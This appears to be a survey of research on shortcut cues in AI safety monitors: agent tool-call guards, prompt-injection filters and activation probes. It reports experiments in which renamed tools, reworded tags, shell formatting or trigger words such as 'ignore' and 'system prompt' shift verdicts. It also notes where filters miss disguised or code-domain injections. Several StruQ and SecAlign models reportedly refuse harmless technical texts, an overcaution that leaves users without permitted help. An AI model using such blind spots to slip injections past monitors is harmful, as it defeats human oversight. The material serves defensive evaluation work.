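TS-Guard's lower F1 is in one respect its better result, because it is 0.18 above the F1 of always answering "unsafe" on the same cases, whereas the higher one is only 0.07 above. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives the F1 of that constant answer as 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe cases. On R-Judge it is 0.690, higher than the F1 of five of the 21 language models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested in that paper, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe traces to some degree. On the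 AgentHarm steps it is 0.836, higher than the F1 of four of the eight models that Mou and colleagues compared.

The right weighting depends on what an operator wants to know. An operator can count steps to estimate how many tool calls a guard will misjudge, or count interactions to estimate how many users' tasks it will disrupt. The choice matters more here because one kind of interaction is much longer than the other.

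### Rewording the tags and renaming the tools

For the paired experiment, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a fixed rule to choose 64 AgentDojo steps that contain the tags, with eight safe and eight unsafe steps from each of the four domains. They chose the steps and wrote the edits before running Haiku on any edited version. They did not retrain Haiku on the edited steps.

One edit replaced the word in the tags with "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT". Another replaced every occurrence of each tool's name with the word "tool" plus a string of random-looking characters. A third combined the two, and a placebo changed only the white space around the data. Haiku judged the original and the four edited versions three times each, in mixed order, for a total of 960 calls.

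| Version | Change in blocking, all 64 steps (points) | 95% range | Safe steps blocked, of 96 calls | Steps blocked less / more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 51 | – |
| Reworded tags | −8.33 | −15.05 to −2.49 | 35 | 6 / 0 |
| Renamed tools | +11.46 | +2.69 to +20.59 | 73 | 2 / 9 |
| Both edits | −2.60 | −8.99 to +2.99 | 46 | 5 / 2 |
| White space only | −1.56 | −6.78 to +2.78 | 48 | 2 / 2 |

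Haiku blocked all 32 unsafe steps every time, in every version, so the edits changed only its false alarms. On the safe steps, rewording the tags lowered the false-alarm rate by 16.67 points and renaming the tools raised it by 22.92 points, twice the effects over all 64 steps. After subtracting the placebo's effect, the changes over all 64 steps are −6.77 points for the tags and +13.02 for the tool names, and both ranges still exclude zero. Haiku's accuracy was 73.4% on the original steps, 81.8% with reworded tags and 62.0% with renamed tools, although the calls did the same things in every version.

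The more explicit warning made Haiku less likely to block, possibly because the new tags helped it separate the injected text from the agent's own proposed call, which was harmless in these steps. If so, Haiku was responding to useful information about where the text came from. The reaction to the new tool names may also be partly reasonable, because a tool with a meaningless name gives a guard less to judge by. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore claim that guards are sensitive to these particular edits, but they do not call the cues spurious.

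The wording of the tags also explains only part of the earlier correlation. With the new tags, Haiku still blocked 36% of calls on safe steps, while in the original data it blocked fewer than 1% of safe steps without tags. Most of that gap probably comes from the injected text, or from having any tags at all.

### What 64 steps can support

The 8.33 points correspond to 16 fewer blocked calls, all on six of the 64 steps. If the edit had no effect and blocked calls on each of those six steps were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would change in the same direction about once in 32 trials. Some steps come from the same interaction, though, so they may not be independent. After the placebo adjustment, blocked calls fell in five interactions and rose in none. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance about once in 16 trials. There is reasonable evidence of an effect, but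 its size is very uncertain.

The experiment also can't show how common such sensitivity is, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose Haiku for having by far the strongest correlation with the tags among seven guards. The other six had gaps of between 3.6 and 10.5 points. When Luna was tested on the same 960 calls, renaming the tools changed its blocking rate by only 1.04 points (−2.08 to +4.41). A compressed, deterministic copy of TS-Guard changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps when the tags were reworded.

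The edit replaced one conspicuous tag with another, so it also doesn't test whether guards miss attacks when the cue is gone. Even if the 32 unsafe steps were a random sample, finding no misses among them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%.

No one independently checked that the edited steps meant the same as the originals. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, included such a check in a related experiment, which left the traces alone and reworded the safety policy that a language model applies to them. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's scope, exceptions and four other properties. Haiku 4.5 changed 3.6% more verdicts after these rewrites than when it read the same policy twice. For GPT-5.4-mini the excess was a statistically insignificant 1.1%, because it changed 6.8% of its verdicts even when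 the policy stayed the same. Without repeated calls to measure that baseline, it would have looked like the least stable of the four small models tested.

### The same action as a shell command

In a second study, *ToolRosetta* (2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger avoided changing the meaning of the 1,938 steps they used from the same AgentDojo and AgentHarm data. A program rewrote each tool call as a line of Python or a shell command, and a parser confirmed that the original tool and arguments could be recovered exactly. Many coding agents write their actions this way, but most guard benchmarks use structured records.

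The shell form raised TS-Guard's false-alarm rate on the AgentDojo steps from 7.8% to 29%. Its recall also rose, by 6.6 points, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.903 to 0.829, so the guard blocked more steps and became worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones. False-alarm rates rose by 27 to 47 points for three other specialised guards, including AgentDoG, but by only 0.3 points for a fifth, StepGuard. The general-purpose models changed much less, with false-alarm rates rising by at most 3.4 points. Python had a smaller effect than shell on all four guards with large increases.

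Rewording the tags had hardly affected TS-Guard, but the shell form changed 19% of its decisions on the AgentDojo steps. As in the Haiku experiment, performance worsened almost entirely on harmless work, and no guard's recall fell by more than 1.5 points.

StepGuard's training data included pairs of steps with the same context but different actions, which might have trained it to respond to what an action does. Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five specialised guards are too few to identify the reason. A parser of about forty lines completely removes the effect of their own rewrites by restoring the structured record before the guard reads it. The parser works because each command contains exactly one tool call in a known format. It would not handle arbitrary code written by an agent.

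## Prompt-injection filters and the words that attacks contain

A prompt-injection filter is a small classifier that reads one input, such as a user's prompt or a tool observation, and scores how likely it is to be an injection. It judges only text, whereas the guards in the previous section judge what an agent is about to do. Inputs that score too high never reach the language model. Filters are fast enough to check everything an agent reads. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports about 15 milliseconds per input for a typical filter and 7.9 seconds for GPT-4o prompted to do the same job.

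Injections often tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions or to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions from the developer). In a filter's training data, "ignore" and "system prompt" may therefore predict the label better than any sign of intent the filter can detect. This is the mutual-information condition from the first section. But people also use these words harmlessly. One harmless example in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) is a list of files for a program to ignore, followed by a question about whether another file belongs on it.

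### NotInject and the word "ignore"

To count false alarms of this kind, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless prompts and in a collection of attacks, and calculated for each word w

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is its rank among the harmless prompts and R_m its rank among the attacks. A word that ranked 4,000th in harmless prompts and 50th in attacks would have a Δr of 3,950. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then discarded words with no particular link to attacks, which left 113 trigger words. From these, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three.

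The table gives false-alarm rates, except for the last column.

| Filter or model | Ordinary harmless prompts | One trigger word | Two | Three | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 73% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 14% | 24% | 52% | 54% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 9% | 10% | 7% | 20% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 9% | 4% | 14% | 21% | 79% |
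| InjecGuard | 14% | 9% | 11% | 19% | 77% |

The problem is clearest in ProtectAI v2, which flagged 14% of ordinary prompts but about half of the NotInject prompts with two or three trigger words. Prompt Guard flagged nearly all of NotInject, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary prompts, so its result has little to do with trigger words. Llama Guard 3 made almost no mistakes on NotInject because it rarely flags anything, and it missed 72% of the attacks. The mix of topics also changes between the columns, along with the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41.

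Li and Liu also looked at attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each word. Given a question about whether one can ignore a warning in one's code, ProtectAI v2 put most of its attention on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection. InjecGuard, which Li and Liu trained, spread its attention over the whole sentence and let it through. This fits the idea that the word "ignore" decided the outcome, but attention weights don't show how ProtectAI v2 would have classified the question without it.

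The 2024 scores are also out of date. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested newer guard models on NotInject. Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 0% on prompts with one trigger word to 3.5% on prompts with three, while Granite's rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, raised no false alarms. These models look for harmful content in general, so they should be less likely to flag the word "ignore" than a filter trained on injections.

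### The same prompt with and without the word

The matched design of Li and colleagues, outlined earlier, is a more direct test. If a filter depends on an attack-associated token t, then for a harmless prompt x and a neutral technical term r one should find

P(reject | x with t) ≫ P(reject | x) ≈ P(reject | x with r).

Li and colleagues report this pattern and say that a single token raises false refusals by up to 50%. However, they give no figures for the neutral term, and their main comparison is between almost 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and the 113 NotInject prompts with three trigger words each, not between copies of the same prompt. The largest increase, 49 points for Lakera Guard, therefore compares two sets of prompts that also differ in topic and style.

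A second experiment comes closer to the design. It removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts and ran the filters again without retraining them.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Three trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
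| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the words recovered 30 of the 40 points for ProtectAI v2. It cut Prompt Guard 2's false alarms from about 13 to 2, so the words caused nearly all of its few mistakes on this set. Lakera Guard recovered only 11 of its 49 points, and Deepset hardly changed. Both must have reacted to something else in the prompts, or to the damaged sentences left by the removal. Removing three neutral words from each prompt instead would have shown how much the damage matters.

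The Lakera Guard figures call for particular caution because Li and Liu had measured a false-alarm rate of 20% on the same 113 prompts, not 58.5%. Both papers give 9.1% for ordinary prompts. Lakera Guard is a commercial service and may have changed between the two measurements.

### Fine-tuned models and the second question

Developers can also fine-tune the language model itself to resist injections. StruQ teaches a model to follow instructions in one field of its input and treat another field as data. SecAlign builds on this by training the model to prefer secure responses over insecure ones. Li and colleagues tested whether the original and fine-tuned models would classify each of the 113 prompts as an injection. The original Llama 3 classified 8 as injections, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For the original, StruQ and SecAlign versions of Mistral, the counts were 3,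 17 and 0. These effects are smaller and less consistent than those for the filters, and StruQ and SecAlign don't train models to classify prompts.

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) reports larger effects on 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "override" and "bypass". The original Llama 3 and Mistral models refused none of them, while the StruQ and SecAlign versions refused between 25% and 71%. Meta's own SecAlign model refused almost none, so the problem is not inherent in this kind of training. The comparison shows that fine-tuning caused the refusals, but not whether those words triggered them, because the models were not tested on the same texts without the words.

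Position in the prompt can be a cue too. When Li and colleagues gave Mistral with SecAlign two unrelated exam questions in one prompt, the model gave no recognisable answer to 1% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones. With StruQ, the figures were 2% and 62%. For Llama 3 with StruQ, they were 6% and 90%, but the second question was in the data field, where StruQ trains models to ignore instructions, so part of that difference may be the defence working as intended. The figures count any reply without a recognisable answer, not only explicit refusals. They also come from models that answer questions, so they don't show that filters have the same bias.

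### Harmless prompts about security

One language model, instructed to include certain words, wrote all of NotInject's sentences. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) added harmless prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim fixed every threshold before testing seven detectors on frozen test sets, whose published checksums would reveal any later change.

They trained three of the detectors on their own data. The simplest is logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which measure how prominent each word or pair of words is in a text. The other two are fine-tuned language models, DistilBERT and the larger DeBERTa. Two more detectors, ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, are injection filters from other developers. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B have broader safety aims.

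The main corpus has 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, and all paraphrases of one prompt stay in the same split. A separate set contains 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Of these, 872 come from three public collections of instructions and conversations, chosen because they mention topics such as security or system prompts. The other 600 were written for the benchmark, in categories such as security education and role-play. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases, so mislabelled attacks can't account for many of the false alarms.

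| Detector | F1, main test | False alarms, public prompts | False alarms, written prompts | Recall, disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 98.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 97.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 32.4% |
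| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 48.4% |

All figures are for a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's own default. DeBERTa has the best F1 and flags only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test, but it flags nearly a third of the public prompts about security and related topics. Its overall false-alarm rate in use therefore depends on how common such prompts are. If they made up 2% of harmless traffic and the rest resembled the main test, the rate would be about 1.8%. If they made up 30%, as they might in a support tool for developers, it would be about 10%.

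The TF-IDF detector is simple enough to show where its false alarms come from. It calculates a sum s and converts it into a probability p:

s = b + Σ w(j) x(j), p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Here x(j) is the prominence of word j in the prompt, w(j) is the weight the detector has learned for it, and b is a constant. The words with the largest weights include "tool" (5.9), "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1) and "instructions" (4.5). A word adds the same amount whether it appears in an order or in a question about one. A request to explain why a phrase about disregarding the system prompt is risky scored 0.72, and a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85.

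Shire and Kim could not inspect the neural detectors in this way, but found that phrasing matters as well as vocabulary. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that assign a role, set up an imaginary scene or order the model to run something, and 25% of the others. The source of a prompt had a smaller, separate effect. DeBERTa flagged 37% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions.

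Writing style may contribute to the difference. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased the harmless training prompts taken from public collections, but the LMSYS test prompts appear exactly as users typed them. A detector could therefore have learned to flag unpolished text. The paper does not test this, though paraphrasing the LMSYS prompts in the same way would be a simple check.

### Why moving the threshold does not help

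In earlier sections, several detectors ranked attacks well but had their threshold in the wrong place. Shire and Kim checked for this in the three detectors they had trained by trying thresholds from 0 to 1. No threshold gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test while flagging at most 10% of the public look-alikes. With the F1 requirement in place, the lowest false-alarm rate was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for TF-IDF and 27.7% for DistilBERT. The DeBERTa and DistilBERT figures are averages over five training runs, and the best single run still had a rate of 12.3%.

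In one DeBERTa run, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could stop at most about 5% of the harmless look-alikes from being flagged, because 32% scored 0.9 or more and 63% scored 0.1 or less. Recalibration doesn't help either, because rescaling the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the high-scoring look-alikes would still rank above many attacks.

The search did not cover the other four detectors in this form. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 meets the limit on false alarms, with 8.3%, but its F1 is only 0.904. Using the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data raised its F1 to 0.929, so it also falls short, but in its case the reason is missed attacks.

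### Disguised attacks and unfamiliar subjects

The benchmark includes 405 attacks disguised with altered characters, which a filter that relied only on the exact spelling of trigger words should miss. The three detectors trained on the benchmark's data each caught at least 96.5% of them. Because that training data contained the same kinds of disguise, this result shows that the detectors recognise familiar disguises but does not show whether they would recognise new ones.

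The other detectors had no training on this data. ProtectAI v2 caught 90.6% of the disguised attacks and 85.8% of all the attacks in the main test, compared with 48.4% and 42.0% for Llama Guard 3-1B and 32.4% and 36.9% for Prompt Guard 2. The disguises don't seem to have reduced detection much, but the two sets contain different attacks, so measuring the effect properly would require testing the same attacks with and without disguises. DeBERTa-PI's 97.0% is weak evidence that it can recognise attacks, since it also flags about 80% of the harmless look-alikes.

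A change of subject had larger effects. Shire and Kim assembled 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts in each of four specialised domains.

| Domain | DistilBERT recall | DistilBERT false alarms | TF-IDF recall | TF-IDF false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

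TF-IDF flagged a quarter of the harmless legal text. Its heavily weighted words include "guidelines", "directives" and "internal", which could easily occur in court documents. DistilBERT flagged nearly the same share on average, but its rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

On code, DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks, while TF-IDF caught 91.6% of them from words and word pairs alone, so the attacks' vocabulary can't fully explain DistilBERT's low recall. DistilBERT may have learned to treat code-like text as harmless. It also reads only the first 256 tokens of an input, so it may have missed attacks that came later. A single F1 for all four domains would not show that DistilBERT mainly lets attacks through while TF-IDF mainly blocks harmless text.

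### Training on harmless look-alikes

One possible remedy is to train a filter on more harmless prompts with suspicious wording. If "system prompt" occurs in harmless examples as often as in attacks, the phrase no longer predicts the label. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts to the training data and retrained both neural detectors from the start.

| Detector | Written prompts, before | Written prompts, after | Public prompts, before | Public prompts, after |
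|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

False alarms on the written prompts almost disappeared. On the public prompts, DeBERTa did not improve, and DistilBERT's gain could be due to differences between training runs. F1 stayed the same on the main test and fell slightly in the four specialised domains, from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa.

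The likely reason is that the 419 added prompts closely resemble the 600 written test prompts, although none appears in both sets. DeBERTa seems to have learned that text in this style is harmless. If it had learned to ignore the trigger words, it would also have improved on the public prompts. After retraining, its false-alarm rate on the written prompts was below the 1.2% it had on ordinary harmless prompts before retraining, which is hard to explain unless it recognises the style. Using 100, 200 or 300 look-alikes instead of 419 made no clear difference on the public prompts. Shire and Kim did not try look-alikes from public sources, so the method may still work with better examples.

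Li and Liu make a stronger claim for InjecGuard's training method, which they call "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". After a first round of training, they give the filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token that the filter flags reveals a bias. They then have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around random combinations of the flagged tokens, add these to the training data, and retrain the filter from scratch. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and attack detection rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. An older technique for reducing reliance on shortcuts lowered false alarms about as much but cut attack detection to 65.5%.

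The method finds biased tokens without a prepared list, but adding more sentences can lower the share of attacks caught. With 500 added sentences, InjecGuard flagged 25.4% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and caught 71.1%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same test sets they use to report their results.

NotInject is also a favourable test for this method, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the added sentences and the test sentences from the same prompt template, with one to three suspicious words in each. On harmless look-alikes from PINT, a benchmark by the company Lakera, false alarms fell by about a quarter, from 12.1% to 8.9%, compared with nearly two thirds on NotInject. Shire and Kim found a similar but stronger pattern.

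### The same filter on tool observations

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides an independent test of InjecGuard on agent tasks. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present and ran 15 filters on each tool observation. One of them, PIGuard, gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input and flagged 29.5% of the harmless observations. This would have caused 59.8% of the tasks to fail, because a task usually involves several observations and one false alarm is enough to stop it.

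The flagged observations contained no instructions. For example, PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a short record confirming a password change. The format seems to be part of the cause. On a related set of observations, removing the field names and keeping only the values reduced false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7%, with little change in the number of attacks caught. Similarly, when Shire and Kim wrapped harmless look-alikes in JSON, a common format for tool output, DeBERTa flagged 72% of them. Training on sentences built around trigger words does not address this kind of cue.

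PIGuard also ranked AgentDojo observations poorly. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections, compared with 95.1% on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though none of the attacks in the test half. Liu also found that it had trained on 53 of 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, but as short prompts. This training did not help when the instructions appeared inside tool observations, where the surrounding text was new. PIGuard caught 52.1% of observations with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one it had not.

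Other filters did much better. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the harmless AgentDojo observations and caught 69.4% of the injections at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best filter in the comparison, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the harmless observations and caught 82.2% of the injections. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and the benchmarks, but that data included injections planted in documents and tool responses, which have the same form as the text the filter was tested on.

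### Matching each attack with harmless versions

Harmless look-alikes may work better if each one matches a particular attack. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained with 155,769 harmless "twins". Each twin keeps the topic of a harmful prompt and, where possible, its vocabulary, but reverses its intent, so the same sensitive words appear in both harmful and harmless examples.

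In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested matched examples on AgentDojo. They mainly used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, but report that the same data also helps a text-only filter. For each attack in one common format, they added the same moment of the conversation without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also added the attacker's request as plain text, labelled as an attack, so that a detector could not infer the label from the formatting.

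In applications included in the probes' training data, the median share of harmless look-alikes flagged fell from 98% to 11%. Each kind of added example mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. A classifier still flagged 89% of the look-alikes when only the injection-free moments were added, and 37% of the injection-free moments when only the look-alikes were added.

The look-alikes in the test came from the same pool as those in the training data, so the improvement on them could again reflect a familiar style. A better check uses harmless instructions to human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, because none appeared in training. Retraining reduced the share of these instructions flagged from 90% to 33% in familiar applications and from 82% to 15% in new ones. In the new applications, however, the share of plain-text attacks caught at the default threshold also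 fell, from 95% to 58%. The retrained probes were better than before at ranking these attacks above harmless text, so part of that loss comes from lower scores overall.

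## Probes for malicious prompts: harmless rewrites and unseen datasets

Unlike prompt-injection filters, which take text as input, probes take a language model's internal activations. Probes need little extra compute because the model produces these activations anyway, and according to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs them on tool outputs in many of its products. Researchers train probes for several purposes, including detecting encoded output, but they train most probes for malicious prompts the same way.

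For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the language model produces a vector of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. To build a probe, researchers run the model on prompts with known labels, store the vector from one layer at one position, usually the last token, and fit a simple classifier to these vectors. A linear probe calculates the same kind of weighted sum as Shire and Kim's TF-IDF filter, but uses activations instead of word scores. Training the probe sets the weights in this sum and doesn't change the language model.

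There were good reasons to expect a probe to detect a prompt's meaning. The last token's vector draws on all the earlier tokens, and language models are good at recognising harmful requests when asked. Several studies had also plotted activations and found harmful and harmless prompts in clearly separate clusters. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether harmfulness is what separates the clusters.

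### Unfamiliar requests and word counts

Wang and colleagues used seven datasets of harmful requests and four of harmless prompts. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Every probe was more than 98% accurate on held-back prompts from the same two datasets. They then tested some of the probes on new datasets without further training. Each of these probes had been trained on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, and one of two harmful datasets. The ranges below cover seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

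| Harmful training data | Accuracy, same datasets | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 12–21% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 5–11% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

In 14 of the 28 combinations of probe and harmful test set, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful requests than of the harmless Dolly prompts. A misplaced threshold alone can't explain this, so these probes must also have scored many harmful requests lower than harmless prompts.

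Sentence form may be part of the reason. AdvBench's harmful prompts are commands. Alpaca's harmless prompts are mostly commands too, while the harmful training data are largely questions. A probe that learned to distinguish questions from commands would miss AdvBench and flag some of Dolly, which contains many questions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Probing a different layer made little difference. Even at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets and 23% to 33% accurate on AdvBench. Replacing the instruction-tuned models with their base versions did not help much either.

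For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. On familiar datasets, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. Wording is therefore enough to separate the datasets, but this doesn't show that the probes rely on it. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found the same weakness in many public safety datasets. On some of them, a probe came close to its best score after only 32 training examples.

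### The same sentences with harmless content

The next experiment tested more directly whether the probes depended on form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then ran the frozen probes on these rewrites. Accuracy fell from at least 98.6% on the original data to between 8% and 37%, which means the probes called 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites malicious.

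GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, changing the sentence pattern but not the harmless content. The table gives the share of harmless texts that the probes flagged.

| Model | Source of the requests | Harmless rewrite, original pattern | Harmless rewrite, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
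| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The paraphrases help rule out real harm left in GPT-4o's rewrites, because rewording should not have removed it, but other explanations remain possible. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", and paraphrasing may have removed these oddities as well as the sentence pattern. The published percentages are also too fine-grained to come only from the held-back fifth of the data, so the probes were probably trained on many of these sentences in their harmful form, which would make false alarms more likely.

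This experiment keeps the cue and removes the harm, the reverse of cue removal, so it detects a different fault. Suppose one probe flags a prompt if either its phrasing or its content looks harmful, and a second flags it only if both do. Harmless rewrites in the original phrasing would set off only the first probe, while harmful requests in new phrasing would get past only the second. Like cue insertion, the harmless rewrites therefore show only that the cue is often enough to cause an alarm.

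Wang and colleagues did not test whether the probes miss paraphrases of the original harmful requests. Their results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that the probes would have missed many of these paraphrases, although those datasets differ from the training data in topic as well as phrasing.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models correctly judged 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four of the original datasets, so they seem to contain information that the probes don't use. This comparison left out the harmless rewrites and covered only plain requests. When Fomin used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge in this way, it caught 85.8% of harmful requests but only 7.1% of injections hidden in material such as emails and tables. In a smaller test, changing the judge's instructions raised its detection of hidden injections to as much as 93%,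 but it then also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

### What probes read beyond the words

If probes only recognised vocabulary, they should do no better than word counts on prompts where the vocabulary doesn't reveal the label. XSTest provides such prompts. Its purpose is similar to NotInject's, but it pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

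Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself. The prompts were divided into eight groups, and each probe was tested on the group left out of its training data, so it had not seen the same contrast before. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier, so they used information beyond the wording. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. In this second set, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

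The same study reports a more favourable result when the model changes. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. Changes in AUROC on XSTest ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. A probe may therefore still work after a model is updated, but these results do not show whether it would work on an unrelated model, whose activations do not share the original model's coordinates.

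In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested five probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests that shared a topic and had similar phrasing but asked for different actions. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. The probes had been trained to separate AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, and each had a threshold meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

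| Test data | AUROC, probes | AUROC, word and character counts | Harmful requests caught by probes | Harmless requests flagged by probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench and harmless XSTest prompts | 0.996–0.999 | 0.976–0.987 | 94–98% | 0–1% |
| 70 same-topic pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.535–0.567 | 94–100% | 69–99% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. Yet the probes gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs. Scores also vary by topic, so a harmless request on one topic can score above a harmful request on another, and no single threshold separates them well. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

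XSTest prompts rarely set off Schwarz's probes but often set off those of Wang and colleagues. The two studies differ in training data, type of probe and threshold, any of which could explain the difference. If AdvBench's commands differ in form from most XSTest questions, sentence form may also partly explain the near-perfect AUROC in the first row. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is therefore not enough to show that a probe recognises harmless requests on sensitive topics.

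Probes trained on the matched pairs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. However, a word-count classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, so the language models that wrote the pairs left differences in vocabulary between the harmful and harmless versions.

Wu and Wei took more care to prevent this. They built six datasets of pairs with up to a million examples each, and while generating harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, they tracked words that kept appearing on only one side and used them on the other side in later pairs. They also built pairs of true and false statements. With a million labels, the probe error, 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 to 0.056 as the Qwen2.5 model grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The results fit

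E(N) = A N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Similar laws held for harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. This is good evidence that probes on larger models can read distinctions that are hard to see in the words alone. But Wu and Wei tested each probe on pairs built in the same way as its training data, so the results don't show how it would perform on a new dataset.

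### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin measured the loss on new datasets more systematically, using 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool responses, and attempts to extract a password. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the result for dataset D(i) is

LODO(i) = M(f(−i), D(i)),

where f(−i) is a probe trained on every dataset except D(i), and M is a measure such as accuracy. Ordinary cross-validation also tests on unseen prompts, but it draws them from the same datasets as the training prompts.

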